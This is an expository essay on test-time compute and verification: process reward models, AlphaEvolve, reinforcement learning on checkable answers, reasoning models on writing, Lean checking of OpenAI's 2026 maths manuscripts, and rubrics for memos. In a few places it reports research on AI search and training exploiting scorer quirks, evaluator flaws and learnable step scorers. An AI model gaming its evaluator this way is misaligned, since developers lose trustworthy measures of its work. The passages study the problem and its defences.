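The decline on easy problems looks like overoptimisation. Most candidate solutions to these problems are already on the right track, so further search mainly selects for quirks of the scorer. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, a more powerful method, writes a few steps ahead before it scores the current one. It generally did worse than the other search methods given the same amount of computation, partly because the extra steps use up computation and partly, Snell and colleagues think, because it exploits the scorer more.

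Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty roughly matched best-of-64 with only 16 solutions, but Snell and colleagues did not count the 2,048 solutions per problem they used to estimate difficulty. They also found that, at equal total computation, search usually beat a model about 14 times larger on easy and medium problems. The larger model usually won on the hardest problems or when the developer expected to answer a very large number of questions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that the best search method also depends heavily on the model and the PRM. With a well-chosen method, a model with one billion weights beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500.

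By 2026, systems were choosing their search method for each problem. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), the language model makes ten attempts at a problem. It picks reasoning tools and a search method for each attempt, and a PRM prunes weak continuations along the way. The system then selects the attempt with the highest average step score. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 43.8% to 65.4% on MATH-500, and from one correct answer to three on AIME24, a harder set of 30 competition problems. These figures come from single runs. The baseline was one ordinary answer, so part of the gain comes from extra computation rather than the steering. The gains were smaller on the hardest MATH-500 problems, which Bilal and colleagues attribute to less reliable scores.

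That weakness seems to be common among process reward models (PRMs). *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that PRMs typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse there than language models prompted to criticise each step. Steering therefore helps most on problems that are hard for the model but similar to those the scorer was trained on.

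### Learning to search without a verifier

Developers can avoid verifiers by training a model to imitate long solutions from experts or stronger models. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that under certain conditions this falls behind training that uses verification. Let H be the number of tokens the model may write and n the number of training examples. The model earns a point for every token from its first correct solution to the end of the budget, so faster solutions earn more. In the worst case, imitation falls short of the expert's reward by an amount that grows like

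H/√n,

while a method that learns from right-or-wrong labels on the model's own attempts falls short by at most about

H/n.

If H and n are both 10,000, these shortfalls are 100 points and 1 point, ignoring constants. If H and n grow together, the first shortfall grows like √H and the second stays constant.

The result holds only if the model's solutions to a problem vary a lot in how quickly they succeed and the model has a reasonable chance of writing one that is clearly better than its average. A model that imitates these solutions puts effort into copying all of them, whereas a reward shows which are worth repeating. Setlur and colleagues found that the language models they tested met both conditions.

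The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It mainly concerns training, although the paper's experiments found that simple best-of-n beat s1, a model trained by imitation, at several budgets. The gap is also small relative to the maximum reward, H. In the example, the gap of 100 points is 1% of the maximum, and this percentage shrinks as H and n grow together.

Experts write good policy memos, so models can still learn by imitation on tasks like this, where answers can't be verified. The theorem gives a reason to expect extra compute to help less on these tasks than on verifiable ones. This evidence is indirect, though, because the theorem compares two methods on the same task rather than the same method on two tasks.

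### Evolving programs with AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches over complete programs and improves them by repeated editing. The user supplies a description of the problem in plain language, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that gives each candidate program a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes roughly as follows:

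1. It takes earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The best working programs go into the database. The selection preserves some variety, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

The user therefore states the goal twice, once in words and once in the evaluator's code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, explains that the written description helps convey the user's intent to the model. But the description only influences which changes the model suggests, while the evaluator determines which programs are kept. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve for research in geometry, warns that AlphaEvolve optimises whatever objective the evaluator measures.

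Search can produce impressive results when it has a good evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites work in which researchers used AlphaEvolve to study the metric travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. They established new limits on how close to the shortest route an efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to get. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), other applications include data-centre scheduling, circuit design, matrix multiplication and the training of language models.

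*The Calibration Turn* also points out that this approach to science works only in fields that have evaluators. It can search for a faster sorting program, but not for the best explanation of a historical event or a research question worth asking. It is also impractical where each evaluation takes months, as in a clinical trial.

Even in suitable fields, a good evaluator can be hard to write. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, domain experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and finding scores that led to valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small programs that detect something from a model's internal activity. The researchers held some measurements out of the search so that they could compare them with the ones AlphaEvolve had optimised. After a small run, the probes typically did worse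 on the held-out measurements, and the researchers looked for the cause before starting a larger run.

Later systems have made the method cheaper and more open, but they still need an evaluator. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes EvoTrias, which gives more control to a general-purpose coding agent. A 50-round run costs $41.37 on average. The search still optimises a single number per task, but by default the agent can't read the evaluator's source code, which makes it harder to write programs that exploit the evaluator's flaws.

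### What steering needs that final selection does not

Beam search needs a score for unfinished work. Mathematical work can often be scored before it is finished because a step can be valid whatever comes after it. The opening of a policy memo is harder to judge alone, since a slow first page may set up a good recommendation. Completing the memo 16 times, as Snell and colleagues did with partial solutions, would help only if something could then judge the finished memos. AlphaEvolve doesn't need to score unfinished work because every candidate is a complete program.

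Both methods need a verifier that scores quickly. A beam search that carries 64 partial solutions through 20 steps needs 1,280 scores, whereas best-of-64 needs 64. If an expert took five minutes over each score, best-of-64 would take about five hours and the beam search about 107. On hard-to-check tasks, the search therefore has to use a trained scorer or a language model judge instead of an expert, and that verifier's errors can affect every step.

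The search must also be able to return to an earlier state and continue from there in several ways. Copying a partial proof or program takes almost no compute. A negotiator can't return to the third exchange and try another offer, though a selector could still compare several drafts of the first letter before one is sent.

Fewer tasks meet these requirements than are suited to best-of-n. For example, there may be a judge good enough to choose among ten finished memos, but none that can usefully rank ten opening paragraphs. Steering will therefore probably widen the gap between checkable and hard-to-check tasks, at least while step scores depend on answer keys.

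The main counterargument is that a step can be easier to judge than a result. The effects of a policy may take years to appear, but a reader can check today whether a cited figure supports the claim next to it. Lightman and colleagues also consider step labels safer than outcome labels, because step labels reward reasoning that people endorse instead of using the outcome as a proxy for it. Scoring steps could extend verifier-guided search to some tasks whose results are hard to check, but a memo can be sound in every sentence and still answer the wrong question. Bilal and colleagues' scorer has this limitation by design, since it scores whether each step follows from the last and does not assess the overall strategy.

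### Step scores outside mathematics and code

Researchers have built step scorers for medicine and biology, though mostly to check work rather than steer it. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used medical expertise to define the steps of a doctor's note and the possible errors in them. In one example, the PRM gave 0.03 to an invented referral to a neurologist and 0.11 to a treatment plan that left out an MRI scan. The PRM is meant to pick, from several finished notes, the most accurate one and the one physicians prefer. *BioPRM* (2026) judges each step of a laboratory protocol and cites similar scorers for scientific and medical reasoning. These scorers extend the method beyond mathematics, but they are weak evidence about work on which specialists disagree, because a specialist can identify invented referrals and faulty protocol steps fairly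 definitely.

The cost of labels is another obstacle. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training a model to predict whether a whole solution is right, with the expectation that it will learn to judge the steps along the way. That removes the need for step labels, but someone must still know which solutions are right.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the task's outcome. It also warns that a learned step scorer can be gamed, and *VeriGate* (2026) gives the same warning about models trained directly on PRM scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned scorer with automatic checks that each operation in a program meets its declared specification. These checks are harder to game,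 but they can score only what a program can check.

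## Long reasoning and the tasks it helps

Steered search needs a scorer outside the model to decide which branches to continue. In long reasoning, the model makes those decisions itself, in text it writes before its answer. This needs no verifier at inference, so in principle it could help with a policy memo as much as with an equation. So far, the measured gains have been very large in mathematics but small in open-ended writing.

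### Searching within a single answer

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes. It predicts each token from the text before it, including its own output, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought.

Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91. It might try 9 and 11, whose product of 99 is too high, then 6 and 14, whose product of 84 is too low. It then tries 7 and 13 and gets 91. The model has proposed candidates, checked them and backtracked when they failed. Beam search discards failed candidates, but here they stay in the text, so the model can use the 99 and the 84 to narrow the range.

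This works because multiplication gives a definite result that the model can compute fairly reliably. When writing a memo, the model can also draft an opening, assess whether it is persuasive and try another. But its only check is its own assessment, which comes from the same weights that produced the draft.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Models acquire this habit largely through RLVR, the training that rewards answers an automatic check accepts. One common version works like this:

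1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with its own reasoning and final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The learning algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.
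4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Training doesn't directly reward checking or backtracking, but these become more common if attempts that contain them reach the right answer more often. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theory of why this happens. It treats reasoning as text that isn't part of the answer but somehow improves it, and predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will lead a language model to write such text. It hypothesizes that making a model think already raises its expected reward before this training begins. Developers sometimes encourage reasoning more directly. The training of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning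 model, also rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning between two markers.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measured what such training changes. They compared thinking models, which write long reasoning before they answer, with ordinary ones on six sets of questions. GPT-4o labelled the behaviour in 15,282 responses. The 15 models were small, with 3 to 9 billion weights. Depending on the question set, thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of their responses, against 3% to 15% for ordinary models. Thinking models also considered alternatives and expressed doubt much more often.

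Only some of this seems useful. To hold difficulty constant, Nyandwi and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 250 MATH-500 problems from Qwen3-4B and compared responses to the same problem. In the model's thinking mode, responses with a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than those without one, compared with 8 points in its ordinary mode. Responses that expressed doubt in the thinking mode were right about as often as those that didn't, although training had made expressions of doubt far more common. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was among the behaviours most strongly tied to right answers, but training had barely changed how often it appeared. However, GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled each response, which may have influenced whether it labelled the confidence as justified.

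### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei made the best-known general claim about this kind of training in 2025. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at the same time.
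- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not only accept or reject them.

Competition mathematics with an answer key meets the first four conditions. Averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems gives a graded score, which meets the fifth. A policy memo fails the first two, and any quick check of it will probably fail the fourth. Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when it gets many updates, each with a clear signal.

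People can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but running a good set of tests takes seconds. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

Wei goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also observes that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. His evidence therefore includes few tasks that are hard to check, so it can't show how much more slowly AI has improved on them.

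The law is about training, and it doesn't directly predict what a trained model gains from more compute at inference. Applying it to inference requires assuming that training on checkable tasks teaches a model to use long reasoning well, and that this skill carries over poorly to other tasks. If so, extra reasoning will help most on tasks that resemble the training problems.

### Gains from step-by-step prompting

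Before reasoning models existed, people got a chain of thought by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to the prompt. To find out where this helped, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, went through 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step answers with direct ones. Average scores rose by 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

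Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on the school arithmetic set GSM8K, but made little or no difference on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

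Outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, Sprague and colleagues still found a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset they tested. Nearly half of those gains were on MMLU and a harder version of it, where mathematical questions explain most of the improvement. Others were on datasets built to require several steps, such as murder mysteries in which the reader has to combine motive, means and opportunity.

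To find out why reasoning helps, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. On arithmetic problems, for example, a model first wrote its plan as a short program. Then the model answered directly from the plan, the model worked through the plan step by step, or a Python interpreter ran the program. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for little of the gain. Working through it helped much more, and the interpreter did best in most cases. A chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by keeping track of a calculation, which ordinary software can do better.

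Part of the improvement may also come from the instruction rather than the reasoning. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, told 13 models to answer first and justify the answer afterwards. The justification comes too late to change the answer, but accuracy still rose in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and test. On AMC 8, a mathematics contest for schoolchildren, Llama 3.3 70B improved from 19.8% to 28.7%. On GSM8K the same model gained only 1.5 points, far less than models can gain by reasoning first, so the instruction can't explain most of the benefit on arithmetic.

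Sprague and colleagues' comparison is slightly biased towards step-by-step reasoning, because it uses more computation than answering directly. They point out that a fair test would use the same amount for both, for instance by combining several direct answers. Their results are now two years old and concern only prompting. Sprague and colleagues suggested that models trained more heavily in reasoning might benefit on a wider range of tasks, and such models appeared almost immediately.

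### Reasoning models on open-ended work

In 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The announcement describes a test in which GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, answered difficult open-ended prompts, and people compared the anonymous responses. The news article *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that people preferred o1-preview for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but GPT-4o for personal writing. The comparison is useful because people judged the answers, though the two models differ in more than their reasoning.

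Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *R2-Write*. They tested three pairs of models, each with one thinking model and one non-thinking model, on two writing benchmarks and two sets of mathematics problems. WritingBench and HelloBench use a language model to judge the text, while MATH-500 and AIME 2025 have answer keys. The table gives the scores without and with thinking.

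| Models | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

The Qwen3-8B row is the cleanest comparison because it uses the same model with different prompts, while the other rows compare models with different training. With thinking, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME more than tripled and its errors on MATH-500 fell by almost three-quarters, but its writing scores hardly changed.

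This is close to a direct test of unequal gains. But a point from a language model judge isn't equivalent to a percentage point of correct answers, and Liu and colleagues only compared thinking with no thinking, without varying the amount. The models are also from 2025 and well behind the frontier of October 2026, so newer ones may gain more from thinking about prose.

Liu and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the steps in the models' reasoning. On MATH-500, the models often verified answers and backtracked, which helped them reach correct answers. On WritingBench, they mostly divided the task into parts and planned what to write, and they rarely verified or backtracked.

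Reasoning can help more in professional work that follows rules. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, gave models the facts of Chinese insider-trading cases and asked for a full legal analysis. Their benchmark draws on 1,389 official documents, for which legal experts defined the reasoning steps. Prompts that told the model to devise its own sequence of steps consistently improved the analysis, while those with a sequence designed by legal experts had mixed results.

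One of the two measures counts how many of the experts' steps appear in the model's analysis, so a longer and more methodical answer may score higher without being wiser. The other is a language model's rating of the logic. Insider-trading cases also depend on dates, amounts and specific legal rules, so the model has much more to check than it would in most advice.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

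More reasoning doesn't always help, even when a task has a clear right answer. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on simple questions about strings of letters, which a short program can answer perfectly. When the prompt included four worked examples and asked whether a string reads the same backwards, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time without thinking and 88.6% with it. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made essentially no difference on the easier tasks.

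*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. It found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, where accuracy stayed high, and little on a well-known collection of tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. The decline appeared on tasks the researchers had designed to provoke it. They counted an effect only if the confidence intervals didn't overlap and either accuracy changed by more than two percentage points or a measure of numerical error changed by more than 0.05. The study is good evidence that long reasoning can worsen performance under some conditions, but not that it often does.

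Nyandwi and colleagues found a similar dependence on the task when they looked only at responses in which GPT-4o had detected a reasoning mistake. On MATH-500, thinking models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of these cases, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, thinking models did so in only 11.1%, compared with 24.5% for ordinary models. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that quickly recognising the form of an argument is often enough to answer such questions.

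Training can sometimes remove the harm from longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Longer reasoning made accuracy collapse in a model with no reasoning training, and brought no clear benefit after standard reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

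### Task structure, training and checking

Reasoning could help mathematics more than writing because of how the tasks are structured, because of what developers have trained models on, or because a writer has less to check a draft against. The explanation matters because developers can change the training and may be able to supply something to check against, but they can't change the structure of the tasks.

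**Task structure.** A long calculation divides into small steps that each have one right result. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, turn this idea into a theory. They treat answering as a choice among N possible answers, and argue that the error of a single choice among m options grows in proportion to

m^(2/d),

where d measures how many independent ways the inputs vary. A direct answer has an error proportional to N^(2/d). If the model instead makes a series of smaller choices, its error is at most about the sum of theirs.

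Suppose d is 4, so that the error grows with the square root of the number of options. Choosing directly among a million answers gives an error of 1,000 in arbitrary units. Six choices among ten options each also lead to a million possible answers, but their errors add up to only 6 × √10, or about 19. Dividing the task too finely increases the error again, to about 28 for twenty choices between two options. If there are only four possible answers, a direct choice has an error of 2 and two choices between two options have a total error of about 2.8, so reasoning increases the error. In general, the best number of options per step is e^(d/2), which is about 7.4 here.

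In this simple form, the theory assumes that different chains of steps always lead to different answers. That fails for a question such as whether a large number is prime, which has two possible answers but takes many steps. The theory also assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, so it doesn't cover memos. Nadgir and colleagues found that a well-trained model was about ten times less uncertain about the next token in worked solutions to arithmetic problems than in Wikipedia text, which suggests how prose differs. A sentence in an essay leaves many more sensible ways to continue than the few left by a step of a calculation, and choosing one seldom settles anything about the rest of the essay.

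In 2024, Sprague and colleagues found the same division between mathematics and other tasks in models that mostly predate large-scale RLVR, so RLVR can't be the whole cause. It may still have widened the gap, since thinking now adds more than 40 points on AIME. Other training may also have contributed to the 2024 results, because developers were already training models on a lot of step-by-step material, much of it probably mathematical.

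Liu and colleagues distinguish aspects of a text's quality on which people can identify errors from aspects that depend on taste. These errors include wrong citations, repetition, factual mistakes and failure to do what the user asked. A model can look for them in its own draft, but the models they examined rarely did, so a lack of anything to check can't fully explain why the models did so little verification. It is a better explanation for qualities such as originality or the wisdom of a recommendation, where a model may reread its draft many times without learning whether it is good.

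Common-sense questions help separate these causes. They have answer keys, so developers could train models on them with RLVR, and researchers can grade them as easily as arithmetic. But a model answering one usually has nothing to calculate and no way to test its answer. Sprague and colleagues' example asks where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and a person either thinks of it or doesn't. Prompted reasoning added almost nothing on such questions. So a task that a grader can check may still give the model little to calculate or test while it reasons.

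### Teaching models to reason about prose

If training is part of the cause, then training on open-ended work should help. Bhaskar (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, reports that long reasoning learned through RLVR carries over poorly to tasks such as outlining an essay or planning meals. Bhaskar keeps the long reasoning but replaces the automatic checker with a reward model trained on human preferences. This raised scores by 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks and by 1 to 3 points on other tasks, including creative writing. The method can train long reasoning without an answer key, but it risks overoptimisation because it optimises a learned score.

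Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, avoid scoring the model's own writing. They start from a text that is already good and look for reasoning that could have led to it. For a prompt x and a good text y, they search for the reasoning z that minimises the perplexity

PPL(y | x, z) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, z, earlier tokens)),

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. If the model gives every token a probability of ¼, the perplexity is 4. Good reasoning should make the good text less surprising.

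The search begins with a language model's rough plan. The model rewrites one part at a time, and the program keeps whichever version gives the lowest perplexity. The model is instructed not to copy from the finished text. Wang and colleagues produced 20,000 examples this way and trained an 8-billion-weight model on these and about 17,000 public reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics, code and science.

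Training on the public examples alone lowered the model's WritingBench scores by about 9 points on average, and by nearly 13 in literature and the arts. This is consistent with reasoning learned from checkable subjects transferring poorly to prose, but the drop can't all be due to the missing reasoning, because the reduced training set also lacked thousands of good texts. A better comparison kept the texts and replaced the refined reasoning with the rough first plans. Scores then fell by about 4 points, which suggests that the quality of the reasoning matters in itself.

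Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to criticise and revise its own drafts. To create training examples, they had a writer model draft a text and a judge model score it against a list of criteria and comment on it. The writer then restated the comments as if they were its own thoughts and revised the text. They kept only revisions that raised the score, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 3,000 examples so that it could work without a judge at inference.

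The next stage was reinforcement learning. Part of the reward came from a judge that compared the finished text with a good reference text, and the rest depended on the reasoning. Each time the model identified a problem and proposed a fix, it received +1 if the problem was real and the fix suited the criteria and appeared in the final text, and −1 otherwise. The reward for reasoning counted only if the finished text was at least as good as the reference, which was meant to stop the model from earning points for elaborate criticism of a bad text.

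The model's WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8, close to GPT-5's 85.9. Much of that gain didn't depend on the new reasoning. Imitating a larger thinking model, followed by reinforcement learning without the reasoning reward, was enough to reach 80.2. Without reinforcement learning, training only on the final texts gave 76.7, and training on the reasoning as well gave 80.7. This 4-point difference is about the same as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and several times larger than the 0.6 points Qwen3-8B had gained from thinking before this training.

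The new habit also improved the reports models write from collected research material, but it made little difference to mathematics scores. About 70% of the useful revisions on WritingBench improved general qualities such as clarity and depth, and only about 20% corrected facts or logic. Models can therefore learn to do more in revision than fix definite errors. However, they learned this from a judge with written criteria, so they still had something to check against in training.

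Both experiments show that reasoning about prose depends partly on training, which weakens the claim that long reasoning suits only checkable tasks. Both also needed a source of judgement to replace the answer key. Liu and colleagues used criteria written by a language model. Wang and colleagues used finished texts, including classic literature and stories that readers of an internet forum had voted for. Well-written policy memos are easy to find, but it is much harder to know which of them gave good advice.

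### Gains are easier to see where answers can be graded

Some of the difference in how much longer reasoning helps mathematics and writing may come from how researchers measure it. Suppose longer reasoning improves both proofs and memos by 0.3 standard deviations of true quality. An exact grader would show the full improvement, but a judge whose scores correlate at 0.4 with true quality would show only 0.12. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the improvement would take about 170 answers at each reasoning length with the exact grader and about 1,090 with the judge. A small study could easily report a gain for proofs and none for memos.

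The choice of tasks adds to the problem. Most of Sprague and colleagues' datasets consist of multiple-choice or short-answer questions, because researchers seldom used chains of thought for long responses. Their one set of free-form tasks relied on a language model judge and showed only a mild improvement.

But measurement can't explain everything. Sprague and colleagues graded both arithmetic and common-sense questions against answer keys, and still found almost no gain on the common-sense questions. WritingBench can also detect some improvement, since Qwen3-8B's score rose by 12 points after Liu and colleagues' training. This is limited evidence, though, because both the benchmark and the training used language models to judge texts against written criteria. The benchmark may capture the qualities these judges reward and miss others, such as whether a recommendation would work.

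In a fairer test, experts would compare texts by the same model after short and long reasoning, without knowing which was which. OpenAI's 2024 test used human judges who didn't know which model had written each response, but it compared two different models. Liu and colleagues kept the model fixed in their Qwen3-8B comparison, but used language models as judges.

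## Building checks for tasks that lack them

A task that no program can check today may become checkable once someone builds the right tool. If people can keep building such tools, measurability bias may be temporary, because more of the tasks people care about will become checkable. Mathematicians can already use computers to check proofs that used to need a specialist. For work such as policy memos, developers ask language models to score answers against written criteria, compare them in pairs or investigate their claims.

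### Proofs that a computer can check

Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose are hard to check without expert review, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) after running a model on ten research-level problems in February 2026.

A formal language such as Lean removes most of that work. The author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. To prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, for instance, the author states that no fraction q satisfies q × q = 2 and then gives the steps of the proof. A reader who trusts the proof checker only has to read the statement.

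Formal checking has not kept up with the output of an unreleased OpenAI model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 of the model's manuscripts, covering 372 families of related results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had published only ten results in August, and all ten had one, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the company noze.

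OpenAI's warning proved justified within a day. The company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and the other two depended on it, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains. It also revised 14 others. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. That is weak evidence for the value of Lean, because the three share one error and more than half of the results had no Lean proof. A better reason for confidence in Lean is that its checker would not have accepted a step with the wrong sign.

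Nobody knows how many errors remain in the other manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few had done so. But few mathematicians could have read much of the material within days of its release.

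Formalising a proof takes extra computation, though perhaps less than finding it. OpenAI reported that its model spent about 88 hours developing a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion, and another 17 hours formalising and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

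A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that no fraction squares to 2, but writes "whole number" instead of "fraction" in the code. This theorem is true and very easy to prove, so Lean accepts the proof. Other mistakes are harder to spot. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. And in Lean's standard arithmetic for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, 2 − 3 equals 0, which can change the meaning of a formula without the author noticing.

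On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. For some results, confirming this should be quick. The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. It shows that the function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A specialist can find out whether the theorem is true by reading those nine lines closely and relying on the checker for the proof.

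The risk is greater when a model writes the statement as well as the proof. Suppose a model formalises and proves a problem correctly on 10% of its attempts, and 2% of the other attempts end with a valid proof of the wrong statement. By the earlier formula for false positives, the first accepted proof has only an 85% chance of proving the right statement, however many attempts the model makes. Mathematicians can avoid this by writing the statement before the search starts and keeping it fixed. They have already prepared more than a thousand open conjectures in Lean this way.

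Even a correct proof of the right statement may be of little use. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that formalisation doesn't establish whether a result is new or important. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof. The quality of the writing also varies. One mathematician dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while another thought the papers he had seen cited other people's work better. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

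Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes claims that have been verified in Lean but, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't consider that he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. Formalisation removes nearly all of the bias if the goal is to know which theorems are true, but if the goal is for mathematicians to understand why they are true, search with a proof checker still favours the part that a program can verify. These examples look more like unequal progress on the two goals than one replacing the other, since there is no sign that formal checking made the papers harder to read.

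A formal language could help with some parts of a policy memo. A program could check the arithmetic in a budget, or whether a family qualifies for a benefit under a written rule. But to prove that a recommendation is the best, somebody would first have to define "best" in code, and stating goals in a prompt was supposed to avoid that difficulty.

### Scoring a memo against written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, usually with a number of points for each. A language model scores the answer on each criterion and adds up the points. This splits a vague question about quality into several narrower ones, and the developer can change the list without training a new model.

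Suppose a city asks for a memo on whether to make its buses free. Memo A recommends free buses, while Memo B recommends running more buses instead because the existing ones are full at rush hour. The criteria and scores here are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B | What the criterion misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one option clearly | 2 | 2 | 2 | Whether it is the right option |
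| Gives the yearly cost, with a source | 3 | 3 | 3 | Whether the figure applies to this city |
| Compares at least two alternatives | 2 | 2 | 0 | Whether anyone would seriously consider them |
| Names a group that would lose out | 2 | 2 | 2 | How much that group would lose |
| Says what evidence would change the advice | 1 | 1 | 1 | Whether the city could get that evidence |
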